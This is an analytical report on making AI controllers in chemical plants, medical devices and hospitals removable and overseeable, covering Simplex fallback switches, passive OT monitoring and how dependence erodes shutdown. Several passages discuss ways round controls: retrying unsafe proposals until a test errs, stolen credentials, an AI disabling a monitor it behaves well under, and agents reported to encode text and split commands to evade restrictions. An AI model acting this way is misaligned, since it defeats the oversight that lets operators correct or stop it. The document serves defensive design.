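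A switch that waited for the danger limit would let the temperature reach 204°C. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point before the limit. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and the time between checks.

If the delay doubles to 24 seconds, the switching point drops to 132°C. The table lists the switching point for several delays and shows what happens if the delay changes and nobody adjusts it.

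| Total delay | Latest safe switching point | Peak temperature if the switch still acts at 156°C |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 168°C | 168°C |
| 12 seconds | 156°C | 180°C |
| 24 seconds | 132°C | 204°C |
| 60 seconds | 60°C | 276°C |

An AI can control a reaction that has to run at 150°C if the delay is 12 seconds but not if it is 24 seconds, because with the longer delay the reaction's normal temperature would already be past the switching point. The last row roughly matches a plant whose fallback is a person who needs a minute to notice the alarm and open a valve. The delay can also grow without anyone noticing, for example when a cooling valve starts to stick.

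The calculation assumes the cooling works at any temperature below 180°C. In a real runaway reaction, the heat produced rises much faster with temperature than the heat a cooling system can remove. If the cooling could not keep up above 170°C, the recoverable set would end there, and the switching point would fall to 146°C. If the thermometer might also read 3°C too low, the switching point would fall to 143°C.

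Always designing for the worst case is safe but wasteful. Near the end of a batch, when little material is left to react, the temperature might rise by at most 0.5°C a second, so a switching point of 174°C would be enough. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that a Simplex system can give its main controller only as much freedom as engineers can certify for the fallback. Their design, for mobile robots, calculates the safe region from current conditions and chooses among several fallbacks. It stayed safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller had learned by imitation.

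As long as the switch keeps the process inside the recoverable set, operators can hand control from the AI to the fallback at any moment, even if their concern has nothing to do with temperature. A switch that monitors only temperature would miss many such concerns, since an AI could leak the plant's data or mislead its operators while holding the reactor at exactly 140°C. *S3A* (2012) describes a Simplex switch that also monitors the computer, to catch malware in the complex controller.

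### Whether the AI could get past the switch

Once a plant relies on a switch, somebody has to ask, as Hobbs and colleagues do, "who checks the checker?" Supporters of Simplex answer that the switch and the fallback should be simple enough to verify completely. But a correct switch can still base its decisions on uncertain measurements, and *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways this can go wrong.

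The first is repeated attempts. Suppose a statistical test wrongly accepts an unsafe action 5% of the time. If an AI proposes another unsafe action after each rejection, the test has another chance to make an error. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. The AI doesn't have to be trying to defeat the test, since many planning systems retry until something works.

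Wan and colleagues address this by having the switch compute the full set of acceptable actions before it checks any proposal, and limit the probability that this set contains even one unsafe action. The number of attempts then no longer affects the limit. They proved that if the fallback is sound and the AI has no other route to the equipment, the resulting limit on the risk of a safety violation holds for any AI, including a hostile one or one swapped in partway through. This is an unusually strong guarantee for a system whose goals nobody knows. Its weak point is the assumption that the AI has no other route, which would be false if the AI had stolen an engineer's password.

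Poor sensors are the other problem. Suppose two conditions of the reactor produce the same readings, and adding more of an ingredient is safe in one and disastrous in the other. If the switch must block the addition at least 95% of the time in the dangerous condition, it will also block it at least 95% of the time in the safe one. Collecting more of the same readings won't help. The plant's operators need a sensor that distinguishes the two conditions, or they have to accept a switch that blocks many harmless actions.

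### Handing over without a jolt

A fallback that takes over with out-of-date settings can create a new problem. Suppose the AI is holding a cooling valve 70% open, and the conventional controller has been idle since the morning, when 40% was enough. If the controller resumes at 40%, the valve will partly close just when the operators are trying to make the plant safer. Many industrial controllers are prone to this because they keep a running total of past errors, which goes out of date while they are idle.

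Engineers avoid the jump by having the fallback follow the live state of the process before it takes over. Sha and colleagues describe how to replace one piece of control software with another. The new software receives live data and calculates commands, which the system monitors but doesn't use. Once those commands have settled, the system switches from the old software's output to the new software's. In an emergency there is no time to wait for that, so a fallback for an AI controller has to be calculating commands in the background all the time.

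Starting the fallback from the AI's last command makes the handover smooth, but if that command was faulty, the fault continues. The fallback should work from the measured state of the plant, even if it has to move the valve sharply to correct the temperature.

The system also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. Switching rapidly between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the fallback keep control for a minimum time. Hobbs and colleagues also describe latched designs, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a human operator having assessed the problem. A latch is the better choice when operators suspect the AI itself, because a temperature that returns to normal under the fallback is evidence that the fallback works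 but gives no reason to trust the AI again.

### Medical devices that return to a preset dose

Medicine has long had to deal with this problem. Sha gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump as a whole has to be safe whatever the patient does.

Other devices measure the patient's condition and adjust the treatment themselves. The international standard for these closed-loop devices, IEC 60601-1-10, requires a fallback mode that the device enters when it can no longer control the treatment as intended. In nonbinding guidance from 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration also asks manufacturers of these devices to plan for fallback modes.

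Automated insulin delivery shows how this works. Suppose a patient's preset rate is 1 unit of insulin an hour, and the algorithm has raised it to 3 because glucose is climbing. Then the sensor falls off. Continuing at 3 units could push the patient's glucose dangerously low, and stopping the insulin would eventually be dangerous too. The pump therefore goes back to 1 unit an hour. This fallback is much less capable than the algorithm, but it still works when the sensor fails because it doesn't need glucose readings.

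The idea of a recoverable set also applies here. Insulin keeps acting for hours after the pump delivers it, so if the algorithm has just given far too much, returning to the preset rate only adds to the overdose. A safe design therefore has to limit how much insulin the algorithm can deliver in a short time, even when everything seems to be working. The preset rate also can't respond to meals or exercise, so the patient needs an alarm and some way to take over.

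### What the nine agencies ask for

The most official version of this view for industrial plants is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and eight partner agencies. The agencies ask owners of critical infrastructure to ensure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also ask owners to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. Owners should add the ways an AI system can fail to their existing safety and incident plans, including how to bypass or replace it. The aim is for AI to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

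Some of the advice covers what to settle with the vendor before buying. Owners should specify when they can disable AI features, and keep that control themselves. They should also ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud, because a plant that relies on that connection will need its fallback without warning if the connection fails.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves the hardest engineering, choosing a threshold, to the owner. An owner who set one at 175°C in the reactor example would be following the guidance but would still act far too late. A threshold based on the quality of the AI's outputs could miss the problem altogether, because the outputs may look normal while the process drifts towards the edge of the recoverable set. A plant needs one threshold for the AI's performance and another for the state of the process, and the second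 has to allow for the delay in switching.

### Falling back to a weaker model

Some people want to extend this approach to general-purpose models, under the name "safe fallback". If a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer shuts it down and moves its work to a weaker model that people have more reason to trust, or to software that doesn't use AI. The switch is temporary, and the developer and its customers plan and test it in advance for each important use.

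Suppose a hospital uses a developer's newest model to check medication orders, and the developer receives credible evidence that copies of the model are cooperating in a cyberattack. The developer warns the hospital and redirects the hospital's requests to last year's model, with instructions adapted to that model. The hospital brings in extra pharmacists because the older model misses more errors. Once the developer has found and fixed the problem, it switches the hospital back to the newer model.

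Supporters compare requiring a fallback to requiring hospitals to have backup power. They argue that regulation may be necessary because a developer earns money from keeping its best model running, while much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The AI Kill Switch Act's provision on backups is a small step toward such a requirement.

An older, weaker model is a much less certain fallback than a verified controller. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that systems built on general-purpose models typically have no certified operating region and no verified fallback with formal conditions for switching to it. The older model is more trustworthy only in that people have used it longer and it is less capable of causing serious harm. It may also be easier for attackers to manipulate.

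It is also unclear what a recoverable state would mean for an agent doing office work. An agent stopped halfway through reorganising a pharmacy's stock records may leave records that the older model can't interpret. A rough equivalent would be to limit how many irreversible changes the agent can have in progress, and to make it keep a record of unfinished work that a weaker model or a person could follow. Neither measure would provide nearly as strong a guarantee as engineers can give for a reactor, but both would make the agent easier to remove.

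The developer must also have the older model ready. Developers regularly retire old models and reassign the computers that ran them. A model that exists only as a file in storage would be of little use if a million customers had to switch to it in the same hour.

### Fallbacks that decay

A fallback that nobody uses tends to stop working. Engineers replace a sensor and update the AI's software but forget to update the old controller. Staff forget the procedure, and it is a large, separate question whether people can take over competently at all.

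Suppose a successful handover costs 0.5, and a failed one forces a shutdown that costs 20 more. If the handover fails 5% of the time, its expected cost is 0.5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5. If neglect raises the failure rate to 50%, the expected cost is 10.5. With a possible harm of 100, the stop threshold rises from 1.5% to 10.5%, even though the plant's documented fallback is unchanged. The operators may not know that the fallback has become less reliable until they need it.

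Changes in how the plant is run can also make its fallback less reliable. If an AI controls temperature more precisely than the old controller, managers have a reason to run the reactor hotter to increase output. In the earlier example, they might go from 140°C to 155°C without passing the switching point of 156°C. The fallback hasn't changed, but the margin has shrunk from 16 degrees to 1, and a small increase in delay would use it up.

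The obvious remedy is to use the fallback regularly. A plant with three shifts a day could run on it for one shift a month, or about one in 90. At a plant like Yokkaichi's, where the AI uses about 40% less steam than manual control, this would give up only around 1% of the saving. That seems a small loss for finding out whether the fallback works, at least where a failed test would do little harm. CISA recommends training staff to maintain their skills alongside the AI, but doesn't ask for scheduled running without it. Smooth transfer requires the fallback to calculate in the background, which is a useful test of its software but doesn't show whether the valves will respond to it.

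### Faults that reach the fallback too

A fallback doesn't help if the same fault disables both it and the AI. A Simplex system guarantees safety only while its simple controller and switch keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating system fault that crashes either one and leaves the plant unsafe. One response, described in *S3A*, is to run the simple controller and the switch on a separate processor from the complex controller.

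Separate hardware doesn't help if both machines run software with the same mistake. *GURU* (2026), which applies the Simplex pattern to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. Sha and colleagues made the same point in 1995, recommending backups that meet the same safety requirement by different means, as an oxygen mask backs up an airliner's pressurised cabin.

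Shared sensors are easy to overlook. If the AI, the switch and the fallback all read the same thermometer, and it sticks at 140°C while the reactor gets hotter, the AI won't cool the reactor and the switch won't act. Even if the switch did act, the fallback would have no correct temperature to work from. The preset insulin rate avoids this problem because it doesn't use the sensor. A reactor's fallback needs some measure of temperature or pressure, so it should have its own instruments.

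This objection is most serious for general-purpose models. Two models from one developer may have learned from much of the same data, and they may run on the same servers under the same credentials. An attacker who corrupted that data or stole those credentials could compromise both. A model from another developer would share fewer faults with the original, and conventional software fewer still, but the more the fallback differs from the original, the harder it is to find one that can do the work. The deployer therefore has to decide which faults the fallback must survive.

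### When only the AI can do the job

The last objection is that there may be nothing to fall back to. Companies often adopt AI because conventional automation couldn't do the job well, and this will become more common as models take on harder work.

In many cases, supporters can fairly reply that a fallback doesn't have to match the AI's abilities and only has to keep the system safe, a point Zheng and colleagues stress. A drone's fallback can hover or abort the flight, even if it could never have chosen a landing site. A reactor's fallback might only be able to cool the batch and hold it there. The company would lose the batch, but nobody would be hurt.

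Engineers may not have to prove in advance that the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In such designs, the backup proposes a complete plan for reaching safety, and the switch verifies the plan before it lets the main controller take its next step. If the backup can't find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

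This makes it possible to use a capable but unproven backup, but the plan still has to end somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues list some endpoints, such as a ground vehicle coming to rest, an aeroplane circling, and a spacecraft entering a safe orbit. A power grid has no equivalent, because keeping it safe means matching supply to demand every second. If an AI were the only thing able to do that, even a fallback that only kept the grid safe would have to be about as capable as the AI.

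In a case like that, supporters of this view would have to say, to be consistent, that the AI shouldn't be in control yet. It could advise human operators, or control only as much of the grid as the older methods could take back. This would lose some of the AI's benefits, and a company might be unwilling to accept that if a competitor takes the risk.

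## The case for watching without touching the process

Stop controls and fallbacks both need equipment that can change what the process is doing, and this equipment can act by mistake. A faulty stop control could shut down a healthy reactor, and a faulty switch could hand control to the fallback in the middle of a delicate step. Some people therefore want the equipment that watches an AI system to be unable to affect the process. It would only inform people, who would decide whether to intervene.

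Passive monitoring means observing a system from copies of its data, without sending it anything or being part of its control path. Plant operators already watch for intruders on their networks this way. The alternative is active probing, or sending queries or test traffic to a system to learn its state.

Separating observation from intervention also lets people act on weaker evidence. With a possible harm of 100 and an interruption cost of 20, the stop threshold was 20%. Asking an engineer to look into a strange valve movement might cost 0.1. If the engineer would be in time to prevent the harm, the check is worth making whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. The check may then lower that probability to almost nothing or raise it enough to justify a stop.

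### Why operators avoid active probing

A ping is a short message that prompts a computer to reply. A ping sweep sends one to every address on a network, and the replies show which machines are there. Ping sweeps are routine in offices, but *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes their effects in two industrial settings.

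During a ping sweep of a live network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, one arm whose controller had been in standby swung through 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a chip factory, a ping sweep meant to inventory the network froze a system that controlled production, which ruined $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on.

In Duggan's third case, a gas utility hired consultants to run a penetration test, a simulated attack that looks for weaknesses, on its office network. The consultants strayed into a part of the network that was directly connected to the control system. The test locked up the control system, and the utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

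Duggan gives no dates or company names, so these cases show what can happen but not how often it does. The explanation of why they happen is more informative. Industrial equipment stays in service for so long that its processors are often generations out of date, and a burst of test traffic can overwhelm them or the slow networks between them. Programming errors also persist for years because the equipment normally receives only a narrow range of messages, whereas a scanner sends many others.

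Testers can learn most of the same things by less intrusive means. Duggan suggests these substitutes, none of which puts test traffic on the live network:

| What the tester wants to know | Usual method in an office | Substitute in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines are on the network | Ping sweep | Read the address tables in switches and routers, follow the cables, or listen to existing traffic |
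| Which services a machine offers | Send test messages to its ports | Check on the machine itself, or scan a duplicate |
| Which weaknesses those services have | Automated vulnerability scan | Look up the software version in a public list of known flaws, or scan a duplicate |

### How a plant watches its own network

Monitoring begins with a copy of the traffic between the plant's machines. Operators usually get this copy from a network tap or a mirror port, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other US departments and agencies. Zero trust means securing a network as if an intruder were already inside it.

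A tap is a device on a network cable that copies the signals passing through the cable. On optical fibre, it can do this by diverting part of the light. It adds no load to the network, and nobody has to change the switch settings. Engineers must briefly unplug the cable to fit a tap, so they may have to wait for a planned shutdown.

A mirror port needs no new hardware on the cable. An engineer sets a network switch to copy the traffic on its other ports to a spare one. However, the copy can be incomplete. If ten links each carry 200 megabits a second and the spare port can carry 1,000, the switch has to discard half of the copy. Such losses are most likely when the network is busiest, which may be when something has gone wrong.

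The copy can then leave the plant through a one-way gateway, or data diode. A typical design has a light transmitter on the plant's side and a receiver on the other, with no path back. Someone who takes over the monitoring computer can't send anything to the plant through the gateway. The drawback is that the receiving side can't signal for a lost message to be resent.

Monitoring software then interprets the messages. Many plants use old industrial protocols such as Modbus, in which a message might write the value 155 to register 12 of controller 3. The software can read this because, as CISA notes, most OT networks use neither encryption nor authentication. But it needs the plant's documents to identify register 12 as the reactor's target temperature. Some vendors also use proprietary protocols that are hard to decode.

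To pick out unusual messages, the software needs a description of normal ones, which it can learn statistically from a period of ordinary traffic. CISA calls this baseline-based detection. The method works well in plants because they change little, but the learning period has to cover every way the plant operates. If it runs from March to May, the software may mistake the annual cleaning in August for an attack and treat an intruder who was already active in March as normal.

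Engineers can instead write down which behaviour is valid. For the reactor, they might list which machines may change the target temperature, and within what range. They can also check timing. If a sensor normally reports once a second and the software counts two reports a second, someone may be sending forged readings.

Finally, the software alerts a person. A good alert might read "An unfamiliar laptop set the reactor's target temperature to 170°C at 02:14", so that the operator can find out whether anyone authorised the change.

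### Why operators seldom let the monitor block

The monitor could block the laptop's message instead of reporting it, but it would then have to be in the control path, where its own failure could cut off the controller. It would also be especially prone to mistakes in an emergency, when an operator may send a command that the baseline doesn't contain, such as opening an emergency cooling valve for the first time in six years. A needless alert about this command would briefly distract the staff, but blocking it could cause the release that the operator is trying to prevent. CISA advises plants to define carefully what their security tools may block, because blocking can interfere with operators' work or compromise safety-critical processes.

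Plants do allow automatic trips, but a trip occurs when one of a few physical measurements passes a limit that engineers set in advance. Software's inference of an attack from traffic patterns is a much less certain basis for a trip.

Installing security software on the plant's own machines creates other problems. CISA explains that older equipment may lack the computing power to run it, that warranties often forbid installing it, and that most products need a connection to the vendor's servers. Monitoring the network from outside avoids these problems but may detect an attack later than software on the machines would. For example, if an intruder misuses a remote connection, a network monitor typically doesn't show it until the malicious commands begin.

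### What a passive monitor can't see

Monitoring software that only listens to network traffic can't detect a device that sends nothing. A spare controller, for example, may send nothing until the main one fails. An engineer can find it by following the cables.

When messages are encrypted, the monitor still shows that an engineer's laptop contacted a controller, but not whether the laptop read a temperature or replaced a program. In most plants, CISA considers it more important to sign messages, which proves who sent them, than to encrypt them. This suits passive monitoring because signing leaves messages readable.

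Network traffic also reveals little about the program inside a controller. A monitor can record someone replacing the program over a monitored link, but it will miss a change made from a laptop plugged directly into the controller. The controller may then go on reporting normal readings while it does something else. Even on a monitored link, an attacker who uses the plant's own engineering tools is hard to spot because the commands look like those of the staff.

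Many links have no sensor. For *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, Christopher (2025) surveyed 330 industrial security professionals on behalf of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Only 49% had detection tools specific to OT, and 13% reported full visibility of an attack from first access to its effects on the process. Coverage was worst near the process, with 20% reporting full detection coverage for systems that supervise a whole site, 10% for those that supervise a single process or production line, and 6% for controllers and field devices. An AI that moves valves would work at these lower levels. People who answer a security survey are probably more interested in security than most, so coverage elsewhere may be worse.

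Gaps like these give operators a reason to allow some active probing. In 2005 Duggan wanted to keep all test traffic off live networks. CISA still treats passive monitoring as the usual way to list a plant's devices. It accepts active scanning that uses built-in OT protocols or newer equipment, but warns that an ordinary scan may knock an old device offline. At least a quarter of Christopher's respondents with OT-specific detection used active tools where it was safe.

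A cautious engineer might wait for planned maintenance and then query one controller at a time, using the same kind of request as the vendor's software. The reply would include a short code calculated from the controller's program, which the engineer could compare with the code for the approved version. If the process can run under manual control, people who can run it that way should be present, as Duggan recommends for any security test.

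### Which lessons carry over to AI

The rule about one-way data carries over most easily. In their 2025 guidance on AI, CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and gives it no persistent access back in. An AI that receives data through a one-way gateway and advises on maintenance can't move a valve, whatever its abilities or goals. Collecting the data still takes up network capacity. In the agencies' fictional example of an AI that predicts generator failures, data collection isn't allowed to push the network above 80% of its bandwidth.

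An AI that controls valves needs a route into the plant, so a one-way gateway can't contain it. But the system that monitors that AI can sit behind one. The monitor could be a powerful model that nobody fully trusts, since the gateway would keep it from touching the process. It could still mislead the people who read its reports, for instance if an attacker had hidden instructions in the data it reads.

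Passive monitoring also reveals less to the AI than a switch that checks each command. When a switch rejects a command, the AI learns something about what the switch allows and can try again. A passive monitor sends nothing back, so the AI can't learn directly from it which actions looked suspicious.

Existing logging practices also apply to AI, but CISA and its partners ask plant owners to record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Operators in some plants share accounts, and if the AI used one of these, nobody could tell from the log whether the AI or a member of staff had closed a valve. The records should also be kept where the AI can't edit them. CISA's zero-trust guide recommends sending logs of privileged sessions out of the OT network over a connection that can't be used to control anything inside it, and the same arrangement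 would protect an AI controller's logs.

Before an AI takes control, engineers can run it in shadow mode. It receives live data and calculates commands, but these are not carried out. The engineers instead compare them with what the current controller did. The Simplex developers' procedure for replacing control software includes a short period of shadow mode. CISA and its partners also recommend staged testing, first on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant.

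Shadow mode is very safe, but it can't show what the candidate's commands would have caused. Suppose the current controller opens the cooling valve to 50%, but the candidate would have opened it to 40%. The next temperature reading reflects the 50%, so nobody learns whether the reactor would have overheated at 40%. Shadow mode can also miss rare conditions. If a dangerous combination of faults has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day, 90 days in shadow mode have only about a 9% chance of including it.

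Independent physical measurements can help where the AI's records are in doubt. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other temperature or vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Staff can also use basic physics. For example, cooling water that flows at 2 kilograms a second and leaves the reactor 10°C warmer carries away about 84 kilowatts of heat. If the AI's records imply that the reaction is producing 200 kilowatts while the temperature stays constant, either a measurement or the AI's account is wrong. A faulty or hostile controller would have to falsify readings from several instruments consistently to hide a problem from this check.

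Operators also want the process to keep running if the monitor fails. CISA advises plants to build monitoring that adds no new points of failure. Protective software can itself cause an outage, as in July 2024, when faulty CrowdStrike security software crashed the computers it was protecting. A conventional controller can usually run unwatched for a few hours, but an AI that behaves well only when observed would have a reason to disable the monitor if the process then carried on as before. One compromise is to keep the process running, raise an alarm at once, and hand control to the fallback if nobody restores the monitor within a set time. This makes watching and acting less separate, because a lasting monitor failure would change what controls the process.

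Learning a baseline of normal behaviour carries over poorly to AI controllers. A plant's network traffic is predictable, but people often adopt an AI controller because it does things its predecessor didn't. At Yokkaichi, the AI controller moved the valves in ways that alarmed experienced operators but turned out to be useful. A list of valid behaviour is more promising, because a reactor's safe temperatures are the same whichever controller runs it.

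A capable agent may also adapt to being watched, whereas old industrial equipment can hide a fault only by accident. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to study how a typical leading developer oversees its own coding agents. It reports that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged agents for encoding text, splitting up commands and calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions.

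Duggan's advice to test a duplicate works better for AI than for industrial plants. A second chemical plant is too expensive to build, and CISA acknowledges that even a separate environment for testing software updates may cost too much. A developer can copy a model exactly and test the copy with extreme readings, broken sensors and forged instructions, without risk to the process. The results are less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

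### Whether the warning comes in time

Watching prevents harm only if people can detect the problem, decide what to do and finish responding before the harm occurs. Carlucci and colleagues therefore set a safety requirement that oversight must detect problems and intervene faster than the AI system carries out safety-relevant actions. If the AI gets ahead, something must slow it down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. If harm has already resulted, operators must halt the AI, review everything it did while oversight was behind, repair the damage and correct the design before restarting it.

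In a physical process, the speed of the AI's actions is only a rough guide to how quickly overseers must respond. A controller can make a hundred harmless adjustments in a minute, or a single one that ruins a batch the next day. Overseers have from the time of the harmful action until the damage can no longer be prevented.

Suppose the reactor is at 140°C, heats at a steady rate and becomes dangerous at 180°C. The table shows the fastest heating rate at which each kind of oversight could keep it below 180°C, assuming the heating stops as soon as the response takes effect.

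| Form of oversight | Time from the start of the problem to an effective response | Fastest rise it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm to an operator in the control room | 1 minute | 40°C a minute |
| Human review of flagged logs | 30 minutes | 1.3°C a minute |
| Investigation of a network intrusion | 48 hours | 0.8°C an hour |

In the worst case from the earlier example, the temperature rises by 2°C a second and reaches the danger limit in 20 seconds, which is too fast for any of these forms of oversight. A reaction like that needs an automatic trip or a fallback that takes over without waiting for a person.

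The table's 30-minute review delay comes from OpenAI's account of monitoring its coding agents, which Carlucci and colleagues cite. OpenAI reported covering about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, so the delay can matter even when nearly all traffic is monitored. The 30 minutes begin only when an interaction ends, so if an agent does something harmful at the start of a three-hour task, a reviewer might not see it for three and a half hours. In software development, the review may come after a colleague has accepted the agent's code.

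The 48 hours comes from Christopher's survey, in which 22% of respondents, or about 73, had suffered a security incident in the past year. Respondents detected nearly half of the incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours. Recovery took more than a month in 19% of cases. Detection has improved considerably since 2019, when it typically took two to seven days, according to SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024). Both surveys probably make detection look faster than it is, because respondents can't report incidents they haven't discovered.

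These figures are for intrusions. An intruder may spend weeks exploring a network before doing any damage, so a response within two days can be quick enough. The same response time would offer much less protection against a mistake by an AI controller, which reaches the process immediately.

Passive monitoring is much better suited to harm that builds up slowly. An AI may become less accurate over several months as the equipment ages, send out small amounts of confidential data each day, or gradually run a pump harder than its makers intended. An engineer who reads the records weekly could prevent most of the damage in these cases without disturbing the process.

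Slowing the AI down can give a reviewer more time to respond. If a limit on its commands keeps the temperature from rising by more than 1°C a minute, a reviewer who responds after 30 minutes will find the reactor no hotter than 170°C. But limiting the commands would no longer hold the temperature to that rate once a runaway reaction began. The limiter would also be part of the control path, so it could cause harm by restricting a large adjustment that the process suddenly needed.

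Holding back an AI's outputs for review is easier when it makes plans than when it controls equipment directly. The California grid operator can have people check an AI's analysis of next-day outages before anyone acts on it, but a reactor's cooling valve has to move too quickly for people to approve each adjustment.

Even a fairly good monitor can prevent less than half of the harm, because detection, timing and response all have to succeed. Suppose it detects 80% of dangerous faults, half of its alerts reach staff in time, and staff respond correctly to 90% of those. Then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so oversight prevents only 36% of the harm. Perfect detection would raise this to 45%, while getting every alert to staff in time would raise it to 72%.

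### When the monitor can only watch

A monitor that can't act depends on people to act on its warnings. The SANS Institute finds that delays in real incidents and exercises often come from uncertainty about who leads the response and who has the authority to isolate control systems. Even after a clear warning, staff may therefore lose time working out who should act.

CISA wants plants to define beforehand when and where to disconnect systems and who is authorised to do it. In its guide's examples, shutting down early can limit the loss to money if someone has compromised the network that carries the plant's safety systems, but the owner may reasonably keep the plant running if the compromised machine is a disconnected engineering workstation. CISA also warns that cutting off a network can disrupt critical processes, so security staff should decide with operators which functions can continue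 in isolation and for how long.

AI developers' public documents leave a similar gap. Carlucci and colleagues found that the documents they studied name someone who can expand a model's internal use, but nobody who can restrict it. The documents mention the ability to pause a model or fall back to a weaker one, but not who would do so. Carlucci and colleagues note that companies may have such people without disclosing them, but an outsider still can't tell whether an alert would reach anyone with the power to act.

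A passive observer also can't run experiments on the live process. If a valve opens whenever the pressure rises, the AI may be responding to the pressure, or to something else that changes at the same time. Engineers could find out by changing one measurement and watching the result, but that would be active probing. They can try it on a copy of the model, but the copy may lack whatever fault in the real plant caused the behaviour.

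Supporters of passive monitoring can accept that some dangers develop too fast for people to handle and still keep monitoring separate from intervention. The monitor would watch without touching the process, while independent equipment, such as a pressure trip or a switch to the fallback, would handle those dangers. This is roughly how process plants already work, and it is much more defensible than relying on observation alone. But it means that monitoring can't replace the ability to remove the AI safely.

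Carlucci and colleagues treat losing the ability to shut an AI down safely as a hazard in its own right. They would require the company to detect when other systems have come to depend on an AI too heavily for anyone to do so, and to restore that ability before the AI carries out any more safety-relevant actions. A plant with no fallback might be unable to follow that rule without harm, because it can't withstand a suspension of those actions.

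## The case that dependence makes shutdown promises hollow

A deployer may have a working stop control, a fallback and a good monitor, and still decide not to stop the AI. Some people expect this to be the usual outcome. When companies promise to stop a system, stopping it would cause little disruption, often because nobody relies on it yet. They have to keep the promise years later, when stopping would cause much more disruption and the people who made the promise will have good reasons to break it. For example, a manager who cares about a hospital's patients may refuse to stop a system that the hospital can no longer work without. This can happen even if nobody lied and the AI doesn't resist being stopped.

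### From Wiener to gradual disempowerment

In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that people may be too slow to control the machines they build. A driver who notices danger wants to stop, but may react too late to avoid hitting the wall. If people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, Wiener argued, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want.

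The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a different obstacle in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). An organisation can build a computer so deeply into its work that removing it would cripple the organisation, even if it managed without one before. Its staff may then have time to shut the computer down but be unable to accept the damage.

David Collingridge added the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In terms of the stop rule, people know least about *p* and *L* while *C* is low, and learn more as *C* rises.

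*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to whole societies. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people have less leverage over them. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would be reluctant to switch their systems off, and its citizens would find it harder to insist. This version of the argument is the most far-reaching and the most speculative, since it predicts how institutions will behave under conditions no country has experienced.

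Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a more practical version of this argument in *Load-Bearing*, published in December by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute. They argue that owners of American critical infrastructure must add safeguards now, before reversing course becomes "prohibitively costly". They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would give people fewer chances to step in. They also point out that AI depends in turn on electricity, water and telecommunications. An AI that helps to restore a power grid could therefore lose its own power in the blackout.

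Pendleton and colleagues cite the internet as a precedent. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber attacks ever since. This is good evidence that companies adopt technology before securing it, but weaker evidence that they can't reverse course, because most utilities never had a strong reason to try. Pendleton and colleagues are more hopeful about the present, when the money and momentum behind AI could support safeguards, but they think the opportunity will be short.

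### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. For example, a hospital group might use an AI model to plan operations, set staff rotas and order drugs. An administrator could switch the model off in a second, but the drugs it ordered that morning would still arrive, the pharmacy's software would go on using the model's last forecast, and nurses would turn up for operations that nobody was scheduling. To stop the process, the hospital would have to cancel orders, rebuild the rota and give each of the model's tasks to someone else.

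A developer who promises that it can switch its model off at any time may be right about the model itself. But switching off only the model may leave harmful activity running elsewhere, which lowers *s*, the share of the harm that a stop prevents. It may also halt useful work that nobody wanted to halt, which raises *C*. Both changes raise the stop threshold, *C*/(*sL*).

Perez suggests that a component stop could prevent more harm if the law required a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. If holding the hospital's orders for an hour raised the share of harm a stop prevents from half to 90%, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 40% to about 22%. The delay would slow the service every day, and Perez would exempt actions where waiting is dangerous.

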